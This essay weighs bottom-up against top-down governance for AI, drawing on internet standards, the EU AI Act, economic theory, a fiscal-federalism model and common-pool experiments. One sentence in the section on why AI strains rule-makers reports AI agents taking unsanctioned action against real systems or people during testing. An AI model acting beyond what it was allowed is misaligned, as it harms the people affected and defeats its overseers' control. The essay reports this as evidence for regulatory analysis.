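# Bottom-up and top-down governance of emerging technologies: what the evidence says for AI

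## What bottom-up and top-down governance mean

Bottom-up governance is rule-making that starts with builders, users or local bodies and spreads by adoption or agreement. Top-down governance is rule-making by a central public authority whose rules bind everyone in its territory. Most technologies end up with some of both. The balance for artificial intelligence is still unsettled, and much of the dispute is about which approach produces rules that suit a technology that has so many uses and changes so fast.

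The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers, is a familiar example of bottom-up governance. It publishes protocols, the specifications that let computers on the internet exchange data. Anyone interested can join the work, and using the protocols is voluntary. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes a standard as an agreed account of how to do something for those who want to do it, with no attempt to mandate or police its use.

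The European Union's 2024 AI Act is an example of top-down governance. Under *Chapter XII*, a company that engages in a prohibited AI practice faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a ceiling of €15 million or 3%. A firm that dislikes an IETF protocol can build something else and accept that its machines may not connect with everyone else's, but it can avoid the AI Act only by leaving the European market.

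### Four forms of governance

Between a protocol and a statute lie several arrangements that people call bottom-up or top-down rather loosely. Four forms cover most of the ground.

In industry-led standard-setting, companies or their engineers agree on a technical standard, which is a shared specification that products or organisations can follow. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Google's charitable arm, cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four organisations. One of the four, the International Telecommunication Union, is a United Nations agency, so the standards in the dataset can't all be assumed to be industry-led.

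A multi-stakeholder process brings companies, governments, engineers and civil groups together to make a rule. Participants may have an equal vote or just a chance to comment before somebody else decides. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* argues that the label "multi-stakeholder" is so crude that processes with little openness have adopted it, and that some critics have then concluded that all such processes are undemocratic because a few are.

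Polycentric governance means governance by several partly independent centres of authority that overlap and adjust to one another. The idea came from research on American metropolitan areas, where many local governments and agencies serve the same residents. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren defined a polycentric system as one with many decision-making centres that are formally independent of each other (Ostrom, *Polycentricity*). They called it "an empirical question in particular cases" whether such centres really act independently or work as one coherent system (quoted in McGinnis 2015, *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*). *Polycentricity: From Polanyi to Ostrom, and Beyond* later added explicitly that the centres have limited, autonomous powers under an overarching set of rules. Agencies that issue contradictory orders, with no court or agreement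 to settle the conflict, would not be polycentric under this definition.

A central statute is a single text that a legislature passes and public authorities enforce throughout a territory. It can still distinguish between cases, as the AI Act does by sorting systems by level of risk and putting heavier duties on the riskier ones. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review that is critical of the traditional approach, calls it centralised and one-size-fits-all, which is too strong for the AI Act. It is harder for legislators to draw a statute's distinctions in the right places and revise them in time.

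### Three scales behind the two labels

The usual contrast between bottom-up and top-down governance conflates who writes a rule, whether it is binding, and how many authorities there are. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, explicitly merged the first two in a 2022 essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front, where he equated bottom-up governance with soft law and top-down governance with hard law. Soft law consists of principles, codes and pledges that set expectations but cannot be enforced as law by any court. Hard law consists of statutes that legislatures pass and regulations that the executive adopts under them.

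Thierer's own essay cites evidence against equating soft law with bottom-up governance. In a review of 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2016 to 2019, legal scholars at Arizona State University found that governments had started 36% of them.

Newer evidence also suggests that government documents on AI often have no legal force. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. They left out voluntary industry commitments, so nearly everything they counted came from public bodies. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, though the share would be higher without the national strategies and unpassed bills in the count, which could not bind anyone.

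A voluntary rule can also gain legal force without any change in its wording. Faveri and colleagues describe incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation names an existing standard and so gives it legal effect. A voluntary specification can then become mandatory immediately, while the people who wrote it still control its text. Existing law may also make a pledge enforceable. Thierer notes that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, a power that could apply to a company whose public promises mislead its customers.

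The number of authorities also varies independently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year hopes of a coherent international approach gave way to fragmented regulation. Many of the separate authorities in a fragmented system issue binding law, so governance can be dispersed and still binding. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) also treats centralisation, strength of enforcement and private or shared control as separate dimensions, but warns that they tend to come in particular combinations.

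The table places six arrangements on the three scales. The first row follows Alvestrand and the others follow Faveri and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Does it bind? | How many authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF protocols | Engineers, taking part as individuals | No | One body per protocol; each network decides whether to adopt |
| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | A federal agency | No | One author, alongside many sector regulators |
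| AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Governments acting together | No | One text, which each country applies in its own way |
| European harmonised standards for AI | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for those who comply | One set of standards for 27 countries |
| China's national AI standards | The state | Yes | One national system |
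| US state and city AI laws | Elected legislatures | Yes, inside each territory | Many |

The European row is the hardest to classify because it combines bottom-up and top-down governance. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, firms that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching law. This is co-regulation, an arrangement in which law sets the goal and private or mixed bodies write or check the detail.

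Arrangements also move along the scales over time, and people disagree about where they should start. In interviews for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), participants from developing countries favoured UN-led coordination first, followed by local adjustment. Those from developed countries wanted to start with local experiments and use the lessons to inform international standards. The paper cites five interviewees on this point, which is too few to show how common either view is. One plausible reason for the disagreement is that starting locally appeals most to countries that already have the expertise to experiment.

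### Institutional nuance and the six tests

Supporters of bottom-up governance often claim that it is more nuanced. "Institutional nuance" has no settled meaning, but a workable definition is the capacity of a set of institutions to treat different cases differently, use local knowledge, revise rules quickly and give different problems to different bodies. Each of these four capacities can serve as a test of that claim.

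A rule fits different cases if it sets different requirements for different uses. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law closely fits that one use and doesn't cover medicine or policing. At the other extreme are general principles such as transparency, on which the Arizona State review found wide agreement across soft-law programmes. Thierer welcomes that agreement, but agreement on a word is weak evidence of fit, because programmes can all accept a principle that settles little in any particular case.

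The test of local knowledge is whether people who build, use or live with a system can get what they know into the rule. The IETF describes its method as "rough consensus and running code", meaning that engineers judge a specification partly by what happened when they built and deployed it. An equivalent method for a hospital diagnostic tool would have to draw on the knowledge of nurses and patients as well as programmers.

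Speed of revision is the time between discovering that a rule is wrong and replacing it. Alvestrand observed that documents arriving a year after the core decisions are often far less useful than documents available when people decide. A one-year deadline is hard for parliaments and many standards committees to meet.

Division of labour concerns whether each problem reaches a body equipped to handle it. Having many bodies does not guarantee this. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the public bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Duties therefore tended to fall on the platforms, purchasers and supervised firms those mandates already covered, and seldom on the developer of the underlying model. Faveri and colleagues report a related problem, that companies cannot tell which of the competing principles, frameworks and standards to follow.

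A fifth test is whether a system has power over unwilling firms. Without it, a system could pass the other four tests and still protect nobody, because the firm that most needs a rule may decline it. This power matters most where there are spillovers, meaning costs or benefits of one party's choice that fall on others who had no say in it. A firm has its own reason to follow a connection protocol, since ignoring it means losing connections, but it may lose nothing by skipping a safety check. Much of current AI governance is weak on this test. Almost every evaluation body in Schwab and colleagues' sample lacked the power to act on what it found, and no jurisdiction they studied outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

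The sixth test is accountability to those affected, meaning whether people who live under a rule can demand reasons for it, have mistakes corrected and replace the rule-makers. Open participation is only part of this. The IETF welcomes any interested person, but it works in English and gives weight to technical competence, and most internet users will never take part. Elections give a statute a stronger claim to accountability, though perhaps not as strong as lawyers assume. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* cites a survey in which more than 80% of Americans said elected officials do not care what people like them think. It proposes giving affected people a share of the decision-making authority.

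### Why AI strains rule-makers

Regulators usually divide their work by use, with one agency for medicines and another for banks. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit that division, because its capabilities take shape in training and every product built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children, which may appear wherever people use a model, although the model's ability to produce it depends on training data and safety tuning. They also cite a July 2026 disclosure by the UK AI Security Institute of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during testing. A regulator that oversees a single application would have had little chance of foreseeing such behaviour. CEPA's *How — and who — should govern AI?* argues on similar grounds that regulating one sector at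 a time, as governments typically do, has limited reach over AI. But the same evidence supports rules for the model itself, which a central authority could set.

Capabilities also change within months, while a statute can take years. Scholars call this the pacing problem. Schiff's example is generative AI, which became popular in late 2022 and largely surprised European officials who had been working on AI for years. They had to adapt their draft law in a hurry. Thierer concludes from the pacing problem that soft law should usually lead, but the essay doesn't support this conclusion well enough, because voluntary bodies can be slow too. Alvestrand wrote that it is nearly impossible to draw informed consensus from several thousand people in a short time. Small expert groups can move faster than either a parliament or a large open forum, but they are somewhat less accountable.

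A few firms hold most of the relevant knowledge. Schiff lists trade secrets, details of data and model design, and practical experience of which safeguards an organisation can carry out. These firms are the best informed to write rules for AI, but they also have the most to gain from lenient ones. A legislature that excludes them will lack some of the knowledge it needs, but relying on them may produce the rules they prefer.

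Some harms cross borders as well. Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied must deal with companies they can neither license nor tax. Opinions differ on how much one territory's law can affect models sold elsewhere. One argument in their review of the literature is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so strict documentation rules have no effect abroad. The reply is that some safety measures change the model itself, and a separate model for each market would cost too much, so developers follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere. A law that requires changes to the model is therefore more likely to have effects abroad than one that requires only documents.

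### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show which rule-maker should do better under stated assumptions, such as that local people know more or that harms stay local, but not whether those assumptions hold for AI. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can let one group choose its rule and impose the same rule on another, but the groups are usually small and the stakes low.

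Histories of internet standards trace how rules developed over decades, including bargaining that statistics don't capture. But we can't observe what would have happened under a different rule-maker, and successes attract more attention than abandoned proposals. Statistical studies of self-regulation in other industries can compare many firms inside and outside a voluntary scheme. A recurring problem with these studies is that firms that join may have behaved differently even before they joined.

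Audits of AI companies provide current evidence about the AI industry itself, but outsiders can check mainly what the companies disclose, and a company that kept a promise might have done the same thing without making it. The record of AI laws is direct evidence of what legislatures can pass, delay and amend. It is weaker evidence of the laws' effects, because most of them are new and a law can change conduct without leading to a fine.

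## What theory predicts about each approach

In theory, the choice between bottom-up and top-down rules for AI depends mainly on who knows enough to write a good rule and how far the effects of a bad one spread.

### Dispersed knowledge

The best-known argument for bottom-up rules comes from a debate about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Officials lose such details when they compile statistics, because they must group together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that planners must leave decisions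 that depend on these details to the "man on the spot".

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, a 2026 essay, applies similar reasoning to AI. Oncologists learn how an AI tool behaves in cancer medicine by using it, so a regulator could not collect that knowledge beforehand. The essay therefore proposes letting professional bodies, universities and open-source communities govern AI use in their own fields. They would have some leverage even without new legislation. For example, a medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, and a malpractice insurer can charge more to clinicians who ignore professional norms.

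Hayek's argument assumes that the man on the spot can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices, which is often not true for AI. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know why. But a hospital can't learn from prices that its diagnostic model has started to fail in other hospitals, and prices don't make a developer pay for harm to strangers. Incident reports could provide some of the missing information, but someone would have to make hospitals and developers file them.

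Hayek also opposed handing decisions to organised industries. He called this a halfway house between central planning and competition, equated it with monopoly, and remarked that few people like it when they see it. His argument alone therefore doesn't justify industry-led standard-setting. Professional bodies, like AI developers, have interests as well as knowledge. A radiologists' association, for example, has an interest in protecting its members' incomes.

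The knowledge argument seems strong for uses of AI and much weaker for the dangerous capabilities of the underlying models. Knowledge of those capabilities is closer to what Hayek called scientific knowledge, and a few developers and government institutes hold most of it. Cosmos Institute makes roughly the same distinction, leaving most questions about use to bodies within each field. It wants states, alone or together, to handle thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

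### Many centres of authority

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren made a related argument in their 1961 work on polycentric governance. Reformers wanted to merge the many local authorities in each American metropolitan area because overlapping agencies looked wasteful. The three scholars replied that these agencies may offer different services to different groups. A single metropolitan government would be the right size to run a harbour or an airport, but residents might wait two or three years for it to improve a pavement.

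They also separated deciding to provide a service from producing it. Small cities in Los Angeles County could buy police patrols from the county under contract, so each could choose its level of service without running a police force. Proposals for regulatory markets, in which governments license private firms to check AI systems, rely on a similar separation.

Critics dismissed this as a market model. Ostrom answered in 1972 that the three had never intended one, because economic theory predicts that markets will fail to supply public goods. He added that the efficiency of having many authorities depends on three conditions. Each authority's size must match the reach of the effects it deals with, the authorities need ways to cooperate on joint projects, and they need a procedure for resolving conflicts between them.

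Smog in southern California shows what happens when the first condition fails. No city could control air that drifted in from its neighbours, and each could use its neighbours' inaction to excuse its own. Counties set up air pollution control districts, and when those also proved too small, the state took on more of the work. Disputes over groundwater went better because state courts could settle them. National courts can likewise settle disputes over AI rules within a country, but no court has general authority over disputes between the United States, China and the EU about how strict those rules should be.

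### Acting before the effects are known

Timing provides another argument against early statutes. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that while a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

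In response to the dilemma named after him, Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse, keeping several technical options open, and being cautious about large, capital-intensive systems that depend on specialised infrastructure, rather than waiting. This advice counts equally against passing a detailed statute that legislators will find hard to amend and against letting a few companies build a whole economy around one kind of AI system before any rules exist. A statute that expires unless legislators renew it would fit his reasoning better than either. He said less about accountability. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people influence over more powerful interests.

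The strongest reply to the dilemma is that governments have often avoided it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on roughly forty years of experience, finds that rich democracies have managed many technological risks well. Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing pollutants that scientists already understand. In civil aviation, competent organisations use standardised equipment with several layers of protection, so safety doesn't depend on predicting every failure. In the 1970s, researchers paused early experiments with recombinant DNA while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules.

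Control often came late even in the successful cases. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. According to the article, such a delay is tolerable only if the damage can still be reversed. The article also counts AI among the hard cases, because the name covers many activities with different risks, and a law aimed at "AI" may restrict harmless software and miss dangerous systems. That seems right for AI in general but less so for training the largest models, which only a few firms with very large data centres can do. Having so few firms makes control easier, as it does in nuclear power, although the risks are much less well understood than those of nuclear power.

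Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, bases the case for soft law mainly on the failings of Congress, which seldom passes technology bills, and of federal agencies, which seldom revise old rules. The paper cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17% had been updated only once. Soft law, such as industry codes, private certificates and sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), should be easier to change. The survey gives only limited support for this argument, since some rules stay the same because they still work, and the paper gives no comparable figure for voluntary codes.

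Thierer calls soft law a second-best option and allows exceptions to it. He argues that precautionary restrictions are most justifiable for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and that some technologies may even need a ban. Much of his disagreement with supporters of central rules is therefore about which AI risks fit that description.

*Governing Hyperobjects* goes further and argues that nobody can regulate AI from outside. It says AI is too widely distributed, and too entangled with other systems, for any public authority to see all of it. In its view, only rules built into the technology, such as contracts that software carries out automatically, could govern AI. Yet the essay concedes that any particular AI model in use is easy to locate and regulate. This undermines most of the argument, because AI laws generally apply to particular products and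 companies. Someone would also have to choose the built-in rules, and developers who disliked them could leave them out.

### Leaving AI to the common law

Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that existing law is already enough. Common law, the principles that judges develop case by case, includes the rules on negligence and contract, and Dickinson argues that it applies to AI as it did to earlier inventions. Using a deepfake to defraud someone, for example, is still fraud. New technologies since the printing press have aroused wonder, then fear, then legislation, and Dickinson thinks the resulting statutes tend to be brittle and to protect established firms. One example is Mississippi's law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the main platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor,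 said it did not have the means to comply.

The common law is hard to place on the scale from bottom-up to top-down. Cases begin with injured people and the facts of their situation, which makes good use of local knowledge. But a judgment binds a defendant who never agreed to it, so the common law, unlike a voluntary code, can compel unwilling firms.

The main weakness of liability is that courts usually act after the harm, and only if somebody sues. A job applicant rejected by an AI system may never learn that the system made a mistake. If a harm costs each of a million people a few dollars, no one has much reason to sue alone, although class actions help. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

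Dickinson answers that legislators can't foresee such harms well enough to prevent them. This argument is persuasive against detailed rules on how to design an AI system, but much less so against a duty to keep records and report incidents. A legislature can impose that duty without predicting what will go wrong, and the records would help courts decide later cases.

### Spillovers, races and capture

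The main argument for central rules is that a developer that skips a safety test keeps the savings, while strangers bear much of the risk. Reputation, insurance and customer demand can encourage caution, but they work best when buyers can judge a product's safety and are the ones at risk. A statute can bind a firm that lacks these incentives, as long as the authority can detect violations and has jurisdiction over the firm.

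Governments face a similar temptation if developers can move. Each may fear that strict rules will drive investment to its neighbours, and all of them may settle for weaker rules than they would like. This race to weaken standards is more likely over rules for data centres and model training than over rules about what companies may sell, because a company can train its models in another country but must still follow a country's sales rules to reach customers there.

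Both sides use the theory of capture, which holds that a regulated industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Mancur Olson had already given a reason in 1965: a few firms with a lot at stake will organise, while each member of the public has too little at stake to bother. Dickinson treats this as a reason to expect large technology companies to write the statutes meant to restrain them.

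However, the same logic applies to voluntary bodies. A company can pay an engineer to attend a standards committee for years, which few charities can afford. Local and community bodies have a similar problem. Cosmos Institute observes that the people who attend participatory design sessions are usually activists, academics and professionals rather than a random sample of those affected.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, find that both approaches risk capture at the international level too. Lobbyists can influence a single institution more cheaply than many, but when governance is spread across many institutions, powerful actors are better able than small ones to send representatives to every meeting. Capture is therefore a poor reason to prefer either approach in general. It matters more who can afford to take part and whether outsiders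 can see and challenge the result.

### A model of local and uniform rules

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates compared the drawbacks of central and local provision of public goods. *Optimal fiscal federalism* summarises his argument that central provision is too uniform while local provision ignores effects across borders, so local provision is better when there are no such effects.

A simplified illustration of Oates's reasoning has two jurisdictions, each of which sets a rule for AI. Their ideal levels of strictness are a₁ and a₂, which differ by a gap d, and the rules they choose are r₁ and r₂. The first jurisdiction's payoff is

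−(r₁ − a₁)² + s·r₂

and the second's is the same with the numbers swapped. The squared term is the cost of a rule that is too strict or too lax for local conditions. The other term is the spillover, in which s measures how much one jurisdiction gains from each unit of the other's strictness.

Each jurisdiction controls only its own rule, so it chooses its own ideal and ignores the benefit to its neighbour. Maximising the sum of the two payoffs gives each jurisdiction a higher target, a₁ + s/2 and a₂ + s/2. The total loss from any pair of rules is the sum of the squared distances from these targets. Self-chosen rules each fall short by s/2, so their total loss is s²/2. The best uniform rule is halfway between the targets, d/2 from each, so its total loss is d²/2. Local rules therefore have the smaller loss when d is greater than s.

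If a₁ is 2 and a₂ is 6, then d is 4. With a small spillover of s = 1, the loss is 0.5 under local rules and 8 under the uniform rule. With s = 6, the loss under local rules rises to 18, while the loss under the uniform rule stays at 8.

Agreement is difficult even when a uniform rule is better overall, because one jurisdiction can lose from it. With s = 6, switching from local rules to the uniform rule raises the combined payoff from 48 to 58, but the stricter jurisdiction's payoff rises from 12 to 41 while the laxer one's falls from 36 to 17. The laxer jurisdiction will refuse unless someone compels it or compensates it by at least 19. With s = 1, the stricter jurisdiction gains 0.25 from uniformity and the other loses 7.75. Support for common rules from strict governments is therefore weak evidence that such rules would benefit everyone.

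These predictions depend mostly on two assumptions. One is that the centre cannot tailor its rule to each jurisdiction. A centre that knew both targets could set a different rule for each jurisdiction and lose nothing. Setting only a minimum is a much cruder form of tailoring, but it still helps. The laxer jurisdiction has to tighten its rule, and the stricter one may go further. The table gives the total losses when the centre chooses the best possible minimum.

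| Spillover (s) | Local rules | Uniform rule | Best minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 18 | 8 | 8 |

At s = 6, the best minimum standard is high enough to bind both jurisdictions, so it has the same effect as the uniform rule. In practice, companies under a minimum standard must still follow different rules in different places, a burden that the model omits.

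The other assumption is that localities neither bargain nor learn. With s = 6, both jurisdictions could agree to tighten their own rules by 3, which would leave each of them 9 better off and remove the whole loss without a uniform rule. But each could then gain another 9 by breaking the deal while its neighbour kept to it. Elinor Ostrom found in field studies of shared resources that some groups enforce such bargains without a central ruler. Learning also favours local rules, because jurisdictions with different rules can compare which works better, which they can't do under a uniform rule.

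Companies that move to escape strict rules have the opposite effect. If each unit of strictness sends business worth c to the neighbour, both jurisdictions set their rules c/2 below their ideals. The loss from local rules rises to (s + c)²/2, and local rules do better only when d is greater than s + c.

Larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central provision. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that they can narrow the difference between central and local provision. This can happen when local governments spend more on public goods than the centre would, because residents then gain more from their neighbours' spending as spillovers rise.

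Local rules suit an AI system that ranks applicants for a city's public housing. Its mistakes fall mostly on people in that city, so s is small, and cities differ in their housing stock and in whom they want to house first, so d may be large. Central rules suit a model that helps attackers break into computer systems. If one country lets a developer release it without safeguards, attackers can use it against hospitals anywhere, so s is very large. For this second harm, a national law counts as a local rule, and a central rule would be international. Nobody has measured s or d for either case, so the theoretical model can only guide judgement. Both systems might also use the same general-purpose AI model, in which case its release could need central rules and its use in housing local ones.

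### When to centralise between countries

Cihon and colleagues use the history of other international bodies to examine whether a single global institution should oversee AI or a particular set of AI issues. In favour of centralising, they cite the political power of the World Trade Organization. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A central body can also save money and make it easier for poorer countries to take part, since they need to send delegates to only one place.

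When governance is split among separate bodies, they can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as substitutes for the chemicals that were damaging it. But hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment that dealt with their effect on the climate.

The main arguments against centralising are that it is slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a cut of 38%. The comparison shows how negotiations slow down as more countries join, but it is weaker evidence about centralisation itself because both rounds took place within the same trade regime. Brittleness means that a central body may fail to adapt, and its failure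 could discredit better proposals later. Sunset clauses and regular renegotiation can reduce that risk.

Strict commitments also discourage countries from joining a treaty, and the countries that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept them. These countries are in the position of the laxer jurisdiction in the model, except that no world government can compel them. They might accept at least some rules through separate treaties on narrower subjects.

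Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies are organising themselves or falling short. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of an emerging international body, describes a 2025 mapping of more than a hundred AI governance institutions. They had no hierarchy, were mostly in Europe, and differed only weakly in function. Self-organisation should have produced a clearer division of labour, though the mapping predates the most recent bodies.

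### Self-regulation with the law behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that self-regulation works when it is backed by harsher regulation, so regulators need not choose between trusting companies and commanding them. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, fines and criminal penalties, and the loss of a company's licence at the top. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when it complies.

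The argument depends on the regulator and the company dealing with each other repeatedly. A company that expects escalation has a reason to cooperate early, while the remedy is still cheap. The regulator can then save its limited staff for the companies that resist. Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government can begin with self-regulation. If that fails, it can require each company to write its own rules, which the regulator approves and enforces, and use detailed state commands only as a last resort. To guard against regulatory capture, they wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and to have the power to act on it.

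This arrangement could combine the local knowledge of bottom-up rules with the power of top-down ones. Soft law in the United States already depends on a similar combination. Thierer writes that it operates "in the shadow of hard law", since product recalls and liability suits remain available when voluntary measures fail.

However, the threat must be large enough to change a company's behavior. If a purely self-interested developer would save $100 million by skipping a safety measure and has a 20% chance of being caught, it will comply only if the penalty exceeds $500 million. Better detection reduces the penalty required, so inspection powers can matter as much as the size of fines. Studies of self-regulation in other industries have tested whether companies respond to such threats.

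AI presents two further difficulties. Gradual escalation depends on the regulator getting a second chance, but a single release of a dangerous model could do irreversible damage. For risks of that kind, a regulator would have to start further up the pyramid, for instance by requiring approval before release. The sanctions at the top of the pyramid also have to be credible. Once hospitals, banks and ministries depend on a model, ordering its withdrawal may do so much harm that its developer doubts the government would do it. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, and a reason to create the power to order withdrawal, and to arrange substitutes, before that dependence develops.

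## Experiments and field studies on chosen and imposed rules

Theory doesn't settle whether people comply better with rules they choose than with rules outsiders impose. Researchers have tested this in games played for real money and studied it in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that users run themselves. None of the research covered here involved AI companies, so its value for AI governance depends on how closely the industry resembles the groups studied.

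### Two games

Most of the experiments use a common-pool game or a public-goods game. In a common-pool game, players draw on a shared resource, and whatever one player takes leaves less for the others. In a public-goods game, players pay into a fund that benefits the whole group, including members who paid nothing. In both games, each player earns more by acting selfishly, but if everyone does so, they all earn less than if they had cooperated.

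Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, ran a common-pool game in rural Colombia. Eight villagers each decided in private how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Collecting more firewood eroded more soil, which dirtied the water they all used. If all eight spent one month, each earned 645 points, the best result for the group. If one of them switched to eight months, that villager gained 246 points, earning 891, while the other seven lost 434 in total, earning 583 each. Purely selfish players would end up at six months each, where nobody can gain by changing alone and everyone earns only 155.

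### Promises and self-chosen fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether groups can keep promises that no outside authority enforces. In their game, eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool, whose return fell when the group put in too much. After ten rounds, some groups could talk before each decision, while others could pay a fee to fine another player. The researchers also brought back experienced players and let each group decide whether to have fines and how large to make them.

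Elinor Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) gives average results for the version with 25 tokens per player, in which the temptation to overuse the pool was strong. The 90% in the table comes from her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009).

| Arrangement | Share of the maximum possible earnings | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% | Not applicable |
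| Talking before every round | 62% | Not applicable |
| Fines without talking | 39% | Gains disappeared |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Fines that the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion, players fined each other so much that the fines wiped out their gains, and a few seem to have used fines for revenge. Groups that chose their own fines rarely needed them, because players broke their agreements only 4% of the time. Only four of the six groups given the choice adopted fines. The other two earned 56% of the maximum and broke their agreements 42% of the time. The four groups may have had more cooperative people to begin with, so the 93% probably overstates the benefit of self-chosen rules.

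Later work supports the finding about fines less than the one about discussion. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes an experiment with more realistic, nonlinear payoffs, in which discussion increased cooperation but fines between players did not, whether or not the players could talk.

### A weak outside rule in Colombia

Cardenas and colleagues used the firewood game to compare letting players talk with imposing a rule from outside. They recruited 112 villagers from three areas where people depend on local forests and put them in 14 groups of eight. Every group first played at least eight rounds in silence. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five stayed silent but faced a quota of one month per player. Each player in these five groups had a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, and anyone caught over the quota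 lost 100 points per excess month.

The quota worked only briefly. Average collecting fell to 2.6 months in the first three rounds under the rule, but by the last three it had returned to 4.13 months, its level just before the rule began. Average earnings fell from 403 points a round in those first three rounds to 366 in the last three. The groups that talked cut their collecting from 4.39 months to 3.53 and kept it near that level, and their earnings rose from 370 points to 471.

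Cardenas and colleagues call this crowding-out, meaning that an outside rule weakens people's own willingness to hold back. Villagers collected the same amount under the fine, even though it made each extra month of collecting less profitable. If they had cared about their neighbours as much as before, they should have collected less. The paper cites a similar finding from Switzerland, where residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site when nobody offered them compensation.

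The evidence is suggestive but comes from only five groups. One of them did the opposite of the other four and earned 641 points a round, almost the maximum. The fall in average earnings was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard, and penalties alone would account for about 20 of the 37 points lost.

The fine was also far too small to deter a selfish player. Given the low chance of inspection, the average fine was 6.25 points per excess month, while a villager whose neighbours all obeyed gained 43 points from a second month in the forest. The experiment is therefore evidence against weakly enforced rules, such as an AI statute with hardly any inspectors, but not against outside rules in general. No group both talked and faced the quota, so the results can't show whether discussion would have prevented the crowding-out.

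### Choosing to live under sanctions

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between two sets of rules. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants in groups of twelve picked one of two communities, only one of which let members reward or punish each other. Each player then received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to their community's fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members.

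Suppose all twelve join the same community. If everyone pays in 20 tokens, each gets back 32. A player who pays nothing while the other eleven pay in full ends up with about 49, and the others get about 29 each. In the community with sanctions, a member could then spend one token to take three from the free rider. If six members did so, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, slightly more than the gain from not paying.

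In the first round, 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions, and its members initially earned less than those in the other community. By the last round, 93% were in the community with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3 in the other community, and earned more.

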